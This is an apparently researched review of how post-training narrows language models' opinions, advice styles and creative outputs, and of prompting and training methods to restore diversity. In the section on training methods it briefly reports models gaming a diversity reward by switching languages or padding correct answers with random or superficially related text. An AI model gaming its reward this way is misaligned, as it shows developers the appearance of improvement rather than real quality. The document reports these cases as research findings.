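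In preference training, annotators can't choose a religious response if none of the candidates is religious. Zhang and colleagues had a judge model pick the response closest to a given value and trained Llama models on its choices. When the candidates were sampled independently, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time. When the candidates were written to differ, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same judge chose the training answers and graded the results, so it is unclear how large a difference users would notice.

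Zhang and colleagues then used this method of generating candidate responses to collect Community Alignment, an open dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement that they would miss with one annotator per prompt.

### Do people find their own view in the answer?

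A model with a fixed default could still serve people with different views if each answer covered all those views. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, using 1,208 people from across the US, 60 contested questions and eight models. Participants wrote their own view on three questions, voted on other participants' statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each model's answer represented their perspective.

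The researchers grouped people by their votes and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group rates it at least 4 on average, and a model's OvertonScore is the average share of viewpoints its answers cover. They found six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that satisfied only the group wanting stricter laws (61% of participants) and a group with a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights groups by size and would give the same answer 0.66.

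The models' average coverage score was 0.39, or 0.48 with weighting. The score was still only 0.69 when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models satisfied its holders. A model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have a weighted score of 0.52. Seven of the eight models scored lower, so the losses don't affect only minorities. On political questions most models favoured the more popular views, but Gemma 3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often satisfied smaller groups while missing larger ones.

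These low scores can be consistent with Lake and colleagues' finding that chat models put several views into one answer, because the benchmark measures whether people feel represented. Someone whose view gets one fair paragraph out of six may well choose a rating of 3 instead of 4, so a balanced essay could include every view on gun control and still score zero. The scores are good evidence that many people don't find their perspective well represented, but weaker evidence that models leave it out.

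Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that models with higher OvertonScores tended to be the ones that had seemed more politically slanted in an earlier study. A bland centrist answer can look neutral while representing hardly anyone's views. But the correlation was only −0.41 across seven models, so it could easily be chance.

Their automated version of the benchmark deserves more caution than its headline figure suggests. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings on 15 of the questions and reported an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the human results. But each comparison used predicted ratings for only one model and human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks first in Gemini's predictions but seventh in the human ratings.

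Mahbub and colleagues used this kind of automated judge to rate Llama's answers when it was asked to speak for particular political parties. The answers averaged 4.75 for Democrats and 2.80 for Republicans, and the researchers' examples raised the Republican average to 3.88. The gap fits the political lean found in other studies, but human raters would have to confirm its size.

### Reassurance as the default in advice

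Models can also narrow in how they treat the person asking. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, sorted replies to people seeking advice into five approaches, which they call personas. A Healer comforts and a Stoic challenges, both in ways that help people make their own decisions. An Enabler comforts people without helping them face the situation, a Doomer is harsh and offers no way forward, and a Technician gives practical instructions. (The project page *Persona Collapse* uses that term for something else, simulated people who converge on a few types of behaviour.)

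Across 1,280 situations from Reddit, 46% of highly rated human replies were Healer replies, compared with between 91% and nearly 100% of replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The effective number of approaches was 3.87 for people and at most 1.45 for the models. Many people wrote the human replies, though, so some of their variety comes from differences between authors rather than from how one good adviser adapts to different situations.

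Kumar and colleagues also followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through training. The share of Healer replies was 27% in the base model, 70% after SFT, 78% after DPO and 74% after reinforcement learning. They found a shift towards reassurance with all three judge models they tried, but a fall in variety across the five approaches with only one. The shift towards reassurance, most of which came from SFT, is therefore better established than the fall in variety.

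Fine-tuning on human replies restored variety but made the advice worse. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned the finished model this way, the effective number of approaches rose from 2.33 to more than 4, about the human level. But where the human reply had been a constructive challenge, most of the new models' replies were Doomer ones. In a blind comparison, 178 people with experience of giving advice ranked each new model above the original only about a quarter of the time, even when judging what would help in the long run.

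A better method used the human replies only to choose an approach. The model wrote the advice itself, was trained on the versions closest to the human approach, and then went through reinforcement learning for quality. In a second study, raters ranked the result above the original for long-term help 56% of the time, but also thought it somewhat more likely to do harm. Reinforcement learning increased constructive challenge in this case because the starting model already offered some.

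The original model seemed able to recognize when a challenge was appropriate. A simple classifier applied to its internal activations identified 75% of the situations that called for a challenge, but the model's replies included one in only 5% of those situations. This is again the difference between default behaviour and repertoire, although the presence of information in the activations doesn't prove that the model can use it.

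### What these tests can't separate

Multiple-choice questions can make a model take a stance that it wouldn't take in free text. The models that Santurkar and colleagues tested refused to answer as rarely as 1% to 2% of the time, although developers encourage models to avoid taking sides. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models gave balanced answers to contested questions and could argue for opposing positions in a debate, but took definite stances when they had to judge between answers. Survey scores are therefore most relevant to tasks where a model has to choose, such as grading essays or ranking job applications.

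A model's probabilities describe a single respondent rather than a population. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) treats repeated runs of one model as repeated measurements of the same subject. When a person gives the same answer every time, we call this consistency, not a loss of diversity. Testing more models only partly makes up for the lack of a population, because they share training text and often learn from one another's outputs. A narrow spread of answers is still a failure if the model is supposed to simulate the public, or if millions of people get the same one-sided answer.

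Sampling the same neutral prompt can also miss how answers change once users reveal their opinions. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, point out that a model that agrees with everyone looks pluralistic on average, even though each user hears only their own view. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' answers with the claims people made in real discussions and found that coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's belief.

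None of these surveys isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. OvertonBench and the five-country study compare finished models with people. Santurkar and colleagues compare base models with finished products, so their results combine the effects of every step in between. Kumar and colleagues' figures for Olmo 3 separate the training stages but, like those of Karouzos and colleagues, don't separate the effect of the training method from that of its data.

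### When narrowing is intended

Developers have good reasons to keep models from repeating some of what people say, such as false claims and racist abuse. Highly rated advice on Reddit is sometimes cruel, and a model improves when it stops imitating the cruel advice. Wu and Bodhwani add that concentrated answers are appropriate when the people a model serves strongly agree.

It is hard to decide which views belong in this category. Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer doesn't settle this, because a falsehood qualifies if enough people believe it. Evidence should decide questions of fact, so a model also shouldn't narrow the range of answers when the evidence leaves a question open. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* gives the example of whether cranberry juice prevents urinary tract infections. Studies have had mixed results, yet models acting as judges defaulted to "no".

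Evidence can't settle questions of value as it can questions of fact, so a developer needs another reason to leave a view out. Preventing abuse may justify a reluctance to promote extreme authoritarian positions, but it is hard to see how it would justify leaving out right-liberal views, which are part of ordinary politics in many countries. It also doesn't explain why a model asked for comfort after a death should so rarely mention faith. Religious comfort would be wrong for some users and secular comfort for others, so a model that doesn't know the user's beliefs could offer both or ask.

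## Creative range in models and in the people who use them

Researchers measure how much creative range a model has lost by giving it the same prompt many times and counting how many of the responses are worth having in addition to the others. They can't use opinion surveys for this because no poll records how people would finish a story or what joke they would tell.

### How many different answers in ten tries

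*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) did this with 20 post-trained models. The researchers wrote 100 of the 1,100 prompts and took the rest from real ChatGPT conversations. They counted two responses as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so the same plot with new character names did not count. They labelled 1,000 pairs by this rule and trained a classifier to judge the rest.

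When given the same prompt ten times, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced an average of 1.76 different responses and GPT-4o produced 2.88. The smallest model, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, was the most varied, with an average of 6.74. Its responses were often poor, though, and it scored below GPT-4o on a measure that combined novelty with quality. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues conclude that larger models in a family tend to be less varied. That is true of Gemma 2, where the average fell from 5.66 to 3.03 as model size increased, but GPT-4o was slightly more varied than GPT-4o mini. All the counts are approximate because the classifier used to identify different responses often disagreed with human labels (the paper gives its accuracy as 79% in one place and 71% in another).

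Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five responses the paper prints. Like the opinion surveys, though, this compares several people with a single model.

Comparing the same models under different prompts is more useful. When the researchers kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro gave answers about as varied as those of the eight people. Rephrasing the prompt or asking for novel answers helped only a little. The models could therefore give more varied answers than they did by default. Because the study included no base models, it doesn't show that post-training caused the low default counts.

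### One base model, trained in different ways

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) isolates the effect of post-training by comparing the Llama 3.1 base model, at two sizes, with four post-trained versions of it. Three came from successive stages of an open training recipe called Tulu 3, and the fourth was Meta's Llama-Instruct.

When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, all the models favoured 7, but the post-trained ones did so far more strongly. By a standard measure, their answers were roughly ten or more times further from an even spread than the base model's.

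The models also played two games in which predictable players lose. In hide-and-seek, the model picked one of several hiding places, and an opponent who could see the model's probabilities always searched the most likely one. The table shows the percentage of rounds the 70-billion-parameter models won minus the percentage they lost.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
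| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| After SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| After SFT and DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| After SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

SFT did the most damage in hide-and-seek, and DPO did the most in rock paper scissors. Reinforcement learning, the last stage of the Tulu recipe, changed little in either game. This fits the stage-by-stage results for Olmo 3, where most of the narrowing occurred before the final stage.

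The models did better when their earlier choices were in the context. When asked for ten random numbers in one response, all three 70-billion-parameter Tulu models spread the numbers more evenly than the base model did, because they avoided repeats. They most often gave ten different numbers, which a truly random sequence would do only about once in 650 tries. The models had become better at covering the options without becoming more random, and coverage matters more than randomness to someone who wants ten story ideas.

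Creative writing is harder to score. West and Potts had people compare four-line poems by the base model, the finished Tulu model and Llama-Instruct, all with 70 billion parameters. Each model contributed five poems on each of four topics. The base model wrote the poem judged most original on all four topics, but it never wrote the most pleasant one, and it wrote the most preferred one on only one topic. If all three models were equally likely to write the most original poem, the chance of the base model doing so on all four topics would be about 1 in 81. However, picking only the best poem favours a model whose poems vary more in quality, and people generally ranked the base model's poems low on preference.

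Across all the poems, preference had almost no correlation with originality (−0.08) and a modest one with pleasantness (0.34). Training a model on preferences like these would do little to reward originality.

### The same ideas from different models

Someone who keeps getting the same idea from one model could try another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether this would help. They gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models, sampled 50 responses to each request from each model, and used embeddings to measure how similar the responses were.

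Jiang and colleagues distinguish repetition within one model from similarity between models. Responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Similarity between different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82, so switching models would add little variety. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. The study doesn't establish the cause. The models could have learned from the same text or from one another's outputs, and the study doesn't compare them before and after post-training.

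*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the measurement on 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. When asked for a metaphor, responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. But Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a score of 0.8 is weaker evidence of repeated ideas than it seems. Jiang and colleagues had compared it with the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Responses that express different ideas but answer the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically score 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in one of the original tests. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question in a similar style.

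Schaeffer and colleagues got a clearer picture by using a language model to label what each response compared time to. The newer models compared it to a river in 80.5% of their responses, and 43 of the original models did so in 90.2%. The rest were rarer comparisons, such as a glacier or a candle.

Schaeffer and colleagues take these rarer comparisons as a sign that better prompts could help, since the alternatives already appear by default. Their data are less encouraging, because 26 of the 37 comparisons they found appeared only in responses that offered several metaphors. Among responses that committed to one metaphor, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. When they asked for originality in various ways, the most common idea's share fell somewhat, but the number of ideas did not clearly rise.

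People might also choose the river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to check this by collecting answers from people online, but dropped the results because they suspected language models had written most of them.

### Do people's own texts become more alike?

Similarity among a model's outputs matters more if people adopt those outputs in their own writing. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2024), Padmakumar and He had people write argumentative essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike across writers than essays written alone, while those written with GPT-3 showed no significant loss of variety. The difference came mainly from the sentences InstructGPT contributed, as the writers' own sentences remained just as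 varied.

This design comes closest to isolating the effect of post-training on people's writing, though two commercial models can differ in other ways. Both models are several generations old.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had people write very short stories, some with the option of getting ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the stories written with this help more creative and more enjoyable, especially when they came from less creative writers, but the stories were also more alike. No one received ideas from a base model, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the effect comes from post-training.

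Any shared source of inspiration might make people's ideas more alike. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) tested this in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* by comparing ChatGPT with another creativity aid. Different users' ideas were more alike with ChatGPT, so the effect doesn't come from creative aids in general, though the study had only 36 participants.

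A larger experiment had the opposite result. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) showed more than 800 people example ideas before asking for their own. In groups where many of the examples came from ChatGPT, people's ideas became more diverse, although no more creative individually. The way people encounter a model's ideas may explain the difference. Participants in this experiment saw ChatGPT's ideas mixed with other people's, while a writer who asks GPT-4 for a plot may simply use the one it suggests.

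### Do annotators prefer familiar text?

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) traces the loss of variety in models partly to the people who rate responses. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to trust text that is easy to process. If annotators do the same, a familiar joke will earn a higher reward than an unfamiliar one that is just as good.

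The paper models this by adding a term to the reward:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where r_true is the response's actual quality, π_ref is the base model's probability for it, and α is the strength of the taste for familiar text. Putting this into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ e^(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

The extra term raises the base model's ratio between two equally good responses to the power γ. Without it, the ratio would stay the same. Suppose the base model tells two equally good jokes 60% and 40% of the time, and α is 0.1. If β is 0.05, γ is 3 and the more common joke's share rises to 77%. Lowering β to 0.01 raises γ to 11 and the share to 99%.

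Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested whether α is positive using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses in which both responses answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The response to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far from zero.

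These estimates show that raters favour likely text, but this preference isn't necessarily a bias. Clear, well-organized writing may be both more predictable and more helpful, even among responses rated equally correct. The estimates also can't go straight into the formula for γ, because they use the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the total for the whole response.

The explanation also covers only part of the loss. In the paper's test on the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models, the diversity of poems, measured by embedding distance, fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, so more than two thirds of the fall came before preference training began.

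### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no training. The user asks the model for, say, five responses, each with a probability, as if drawn from the full range of possible answers. In one variant, the user asks only for responses with a probability below some threshold, such as 10%. They reason that the most typical reply to "tell me a joke" is a stock joke, while a request for a range of jokes typically gets a varied set, so even a model that always gives its most likely reply can offer variety.

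Across poems, stories and jokes, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests. On the Tulu model after DPO, it kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 23.8% for direct requests. In another test, direct requests to name a US state mostly produced a few states, such as California and Texas. The probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet wrote down for the states, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

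Much of the benefit may come from asking for a list. People rated how different the two responses in each pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Direct request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list accounted for nearly all the improvement. For poems and stories, the probabilities seemed to matter more.

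Later tests found less benefit from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked GPT-4o to list up to 100 answers to simple questions with many correct answers. It covered 93% of the correct answers when asked for a plain list and 87% when also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, asking for probabilities raised coverage by about one percentage point.

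*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that a plain list often beat verbalized sampling, this time on newer models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. The two papers don't directly contradict each other, because Geng, Zhang and colleagues tuned the length of the list and generated up to 512 responses per prompt, while Zhang, Yu and colleagues generated 30 in their creative writing tests. Both support the simpler conclusion that a model repeats itself less when its earlier responses are in its context.

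### Why raising the temperature helps less

The usual way to get more varied text is to raise the sampling temperature. In theory, this could undo a taste for familiar text exactly. If software sampled whole responses at a temperature of γ, it would raise π\* to the power 1/γ and produce

π_ref(y) e^(r_true(y)/(α + β)),

which is the best policy for an unbiased reward with a KL coefficient of α + β.

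Real software applies the temperature to each token instead, so raising it makes unlikely words more likely along with unlikely ideas. If a story takes an unusual turn only when the model picks one particular token with a probability of 2%, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.4 increases that probability to about 6%. But if each of the story's 300 other positions has a 0.1% chance of a nonsensical token, the same change raises the chance of at least one appearing from 26% to 88%.

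Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared verbalized sampling with direct requests and plain lists on poems by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. Verbalized sampling gave a better combination of diversity and quality than the other two methods, and raising the temperature could improve it further. Temperature also didn't explain the results for random numbers, because post-trained models still chose numbers less evenly than base models after West and Potts adjusted for it.

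Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 2, using the min-p filter to remove unlikely tokens and keep the text readable. Extreme repetition became less common, but most pairs of responses still had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this result is weak evidence about other remedies, because earlier human evaluations of min-p had shown no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling.

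### Erased, or only unlikely by default?

A post-trained model that offers varied stories on request has kept some of its creative range. The strongest evidence for this comes from Gacha Decoding, a method from Geng and colleagues that gets variety without relying on the model's own randomness. For a story about a dog, the model first decides what choices to make, such as the setting and the dog's role. It lists options for the first choice, and an external random number generator picks one. The model repeats this for each remaining choice, listing options that fit the earlier picks, and then writes the story. A story set in ancient Rome can lead to options, such as gladiators, that a general list of dog stories might never include.

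With 256 responses per prompt from Claude Opus 4.8, this method produced 7.1 times the diversity of direct sampling on open-ended chat requests, measured by the Vendi score. The researchers counted only responses that scored above 95% of the average quality of direct samples, so poor responses couldn't inflate the result. The method still increased diversity when the model always chose its most likely token, and it worked better with more capable models, although their direct samples were less varied. A model with low token entropy can therefore still produce many different ideas.

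The order of the options matters less here than in ordinary sampling, because the random number generator gives each one an equal chance. But the generator can pick only from the options the model lists, so more draws can't produce an idea the model never lists.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes what a model produces over repeated attempts from what it produces when someone keeps asking for more. Many valid answers and several known proofs of a theorem never came from any of the models tested. Some of these gaps may have existed before post-training, so they don't show that post-training erased anything.

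Other results suggest that prompts don't recover all of the base model's diversity. With verbalized sampling, the Tulu model was still a third less diverse than its base model, although some of the base model's variety may have come from bad poems. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) reports that restoring the base model's weights in some layers made answers more diverse even when the prompt already used verbalized sampling.

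The language a model reasons in also affects the range of its outputs. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), sampling with several reasoning languages raised the limit on diversity and covered more cultural knowledge and values. An evaluator who tests only in English could therefore conclude that a model has lost ideas that are easier to reach in another language.

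Embedding distances can't show which ideas post-training erased. Researchers could collect good, distinct story ideas from a base model, then check how many the post-trained version can still produce when asked for lists, told to choose at random, or prompted repeatedly. This would extend the strategy-retention measure from database queries to fiction. Ideas the model never produced, even after extensive prompting, may have been lost, while the rest would only have been unlikely by default.

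Even if asking for variety fully restored a model's diversity, most users would still get the default output, so thousands of parents who each ask for one bedtime story could get nearly the same plot. Developers could build prompts for variety into their products, or change the default itself through training that rewards varied stories.

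## Trials of training methods that keep several good answers

Developers can prompt a model for variety after training, or they can try to stop training from removing it. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation and inverse probability scaling take the second approach by working backwards from a target distribution. Other methods use techniques also found in evolutionary computation. They reward unusual answers, keep returning to samples from the starting model, archive distinct solutions, or divide one model into several modes. Of the developers whose methods are described here, only EliteReplay's say their method comes from evolutionary computation. The others describe theirs as reinforcement learning or preference optimization, so the parallels with fitness sharing and niching are an outside interpretation.

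### Rewarding answers for being unlike the others

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DARLING, a version of GRPO that gives an answer a higher reward if it differs from the others in its group. A classifier decides whether each pair of answers means the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is its quality score multiplied by that share. If two of four programming jokes play on the word "bug" and the other two are unrelated to them or to each other, each "bug" joke receives two thirds of its quality score and the others receive their full scores.

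Fitness sharing divides a candidate's score by the number of similar candidates, which has much the same effect as DARLING's rule. With only two kinds of answer and positive scores, the two rules settle at the same balance, with each kind's share proportional to its quality. With more kinds, DARLING protects rare answers less. Suppose ten equally good kinds each make up a tenth of a large group. Each answer differs from 90% of the others, so it keeps 90% of its score. A new kind of answer that is 85% as good keeps its whole score, but that is still lower, so training suppresses it. Under fitness sharing, the new kind would become more common as long as it was rare enough.

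Li, Zhang and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 chat prompts. The table shows the number of different answers on NoveltyBench and the win rate on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares responses with those of a reference model.

| Training | Different answers, 8B | Win rate, 8B | Different answers, 70B | Win rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 5.28 | 31.9% | 2.95 | 44.6% |
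| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% | 4.26 | 80.4% |

The quality gains are impressive, but the variety scores should be read with some caution. DARLING's classifier learned from the same human labels as NoveltyBench's own classifier, so training optimized for nearly the same judgement that the test applied. Besides adding the diversity reward, Li, Zhang and colleagues also stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, because the division magnifies tiny, noisy differences in reward. With the division left in, the smaller model's count was only 3.35.

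In one of their examples, a user asked for a single shop to try for a leather wallet and told the model not to explain its choice. The 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Bellroy twice and Fossil and Coach once each, but it gave several lines of reasons each time despite the instruction. Li, Zhang and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully different because the reasons differ.

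On competition mathematics, DARLING beat GRPO by 3.5 points on pass@1 and 7.6 points on pass@128 for a 4-billion-parameter model, and by 1.9 and 10.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. Pass@k can't show whether the extra successes came from new solution methods or from more reliable use of old ones.

The results depend heavily on how the reward measures difference. When Li, Zhang and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences, the model often switched to another language or wrote about how hard the problem was, and its pass@1 in mathematics fell below that of plain GRPO. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a similar problem with school-level word problems. The model earned the correctness reward by giving the right answer, then raised its diversity score by adding random text. The researchers tried giving credit for diversity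 only if the response was similar in meaning to the question, but the model then added superficially related text. The problem disappeared when a reward model judged the whole response instead of a checker judging only the final answer.

### Rare correct answers and rare mistakes

A bonus for unlikely answers can encourage unlikely mistakes. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the bonus only to correct answers. Its method adds −γ log π to the advantage of a correct answer, where π is the model's probability for that answer, so less likely answers get a larger bonus. For a wrong answer, it adds a small multiple of log π, which penalizes unlikely mistakes most.

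The theoretical version uses the starting model's probabilities. Under a KL penalty, the best policy raises the starting ratio between two correct answers to the power 1 − γ/β. If a model starts with two correct answers in a ratio of 5 to 3, setting γ to half of β reduces the ratio to 1.29, and setting γ equal to β makes the answers equally likely. Annotators' preference for familiar text has the opposite effect, raising the starting ratio to the power 1 + α/β.

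Gai and colleagues attribute diversity collapse to two biases. Common correct answers are more likely to appear in the sample and earn a reward, and an answer's probability rises in proportion to its starting value. The second bias can't narrow the mix by itself, because proportional gains leave the ratio between answers unchanged. The mix narrows because training never samples some correct answers. Gai and colleagues also prove that their method can beat a general entropy bonus on both correctness and diversity. The printed inequality for diversity points the wrong way under the paper's own definition, which is probably a mistake.

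Compared with GRPO, differential smoothing raised pass@1 in mathematics by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points, depending on the model and test. Gai and colleagues also compared trained models with their base model. The GRPO model scored 9.5 points higher than the base model with one attempt but 3.8 points lower with 8,192. The model trained with differential smoothing scored 12.7 points higher than the base model with one attempt and 1.6 points higher with 8,192.

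Their most useful result may be an explanation of why entropy bonuses help in some experiments and hurt in others. They counted how many distinct correct solutions each type of problem tends to have, then measured how an entropy bonus changed pass@8.

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Effect of an entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
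| Countdown-3 (an easier version) | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | 15.7 | +3.4% |

The order of the four tasks makes sense because extra variety is more useful when there are more good answers to find, though four tasks are too few to establish a rule. Contested questions are more like Countdown than mathematics because they have many acceptable answers, but no checker can identify those answers.

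### Choosing unusual winners in preference training

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the preference for unusual answers to DPO. Its method, DivPO, samples a pool of responses to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. It then contrasts the most unusual response near the top of the reward range with the most typical response near the bottom, whereas ordinary DPO would contrast the best response with the worst. A threshold, ρ, sets how much of the range counts as near the top or bottom. "Unusual" can mean that a response is improbable under the model, is made up of infrequent words, or is rated as different by another language model.

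In one test, Llama-3.1-8B had to invent a person with a first name, birthplace and occupation. The original model named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. Over 10,000 attempts, the number of distinct values for each detail, divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged 24% for the original model, 8.5% after DPO with fresh samples at each step, and 54% after DivPO trained the same way. The paper's headline gain of "45.6%" is the difference between the last two figures in percentage points, so the relative gain is far larger. But both training and testing used only this one prompt.

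The gain was smaller for complete stories. DivPO trained the model to suggest five keywords for a title, and the original Llama model then wrote a one-paragraph story from them. The test counted the different words in 16 stories on the same title, so it didn't measure differences in plot. With ρ at 30%, the count was about 814, compared with 708 after DPO and 766 with the original model's keywords.

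Li, Zhang and colleagues used DivPO as a baseline for DARLING. DivPO lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's count of different answers from 5.28 to 4.34, a much smaller drop than GRPO caused. The test wasn't independent, because Lanchantin and two other DivPO researchers also worked on DARLING.

### Going back to the starting model

The saved starting model can serve as an archive of lost variants, and two methods make use of it during training.

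DPH-RL (Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL) uses rehearsal to preserve diversity. Before training, Li et al. sample eight answers to each problem from the starting model. Problems it solves reliably, for example in six of the eight attempts, go into a preservation set, and the rest go into an exploration set. The model trains on the exploration set with rewards alone and no KL penalty. On the preservation set, it gets a penalty for moving away from stored correct answers. One version, DPH-F, uses forward KL, which mostly means keeping the stored answers probable, since the starting model doesn't change. Another, DPH-JS, uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the starting model and the model being trained with their average.

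Li et al. trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BIRD, a set of questions to translate into SQL database queries. They also tested it on Spider, which uses different databases, and on mathematics, which was not part of the training.

| Training on BIRD | BIRD, one answer | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics, average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
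| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-F | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Forward and reverse KL did equally well on BIRD. The benefit of rehearsal showed up on other databases and in mathematics, where ordinary training had made the model lose earlier abilities. No method in the table matched the starting model's pass@16 on either SQL test. Preserving answers to every problem did raise pass@16 on BIRD to 76.6%, but it lowered single-answer accuracy to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

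Rehearsal also favors the method the starting model uses most often. If the model gives correct answers A and B in a ratio of 5 to 3, a correct answer stored at random will be A 62.5% of the time. A method that appears once in a hundred correct answers will rarely enter the preservation set.

ReDiPO searches for unusual answers directly. In *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026) argue that methods such as DivPO can't promote an answer that the post-trained model no longer produces. When they asked a post-trained Qwen3-4B to invent a monster for an underground world, all ten samples described a translucent child spirit, so choosing the most unusual one would not help much.

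Samuel and colleagues take ideas from the base model. For each of about 5,500 prompts, they sample 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the post-trained model. The post-trained model rewrites the base model's responses in its own style while keeping the subject. A judge model removes unsafe responses, and a reward model removes those that follow the instructions much worse than the post-trained model's average response. The researchers then pair responses with similar rewards and label the one less like its nearest neighbour in the pool as preferred. They keep the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in diversity and train the post-trained model on them with ordinary DPO.

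The table gives the number of different answers in ten samples on NoveltyBench.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | After DivPO | After ReDiPO | ReDiPO's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 | 134% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.23 | 7.43 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 4.97 | 7.42 | 44% |

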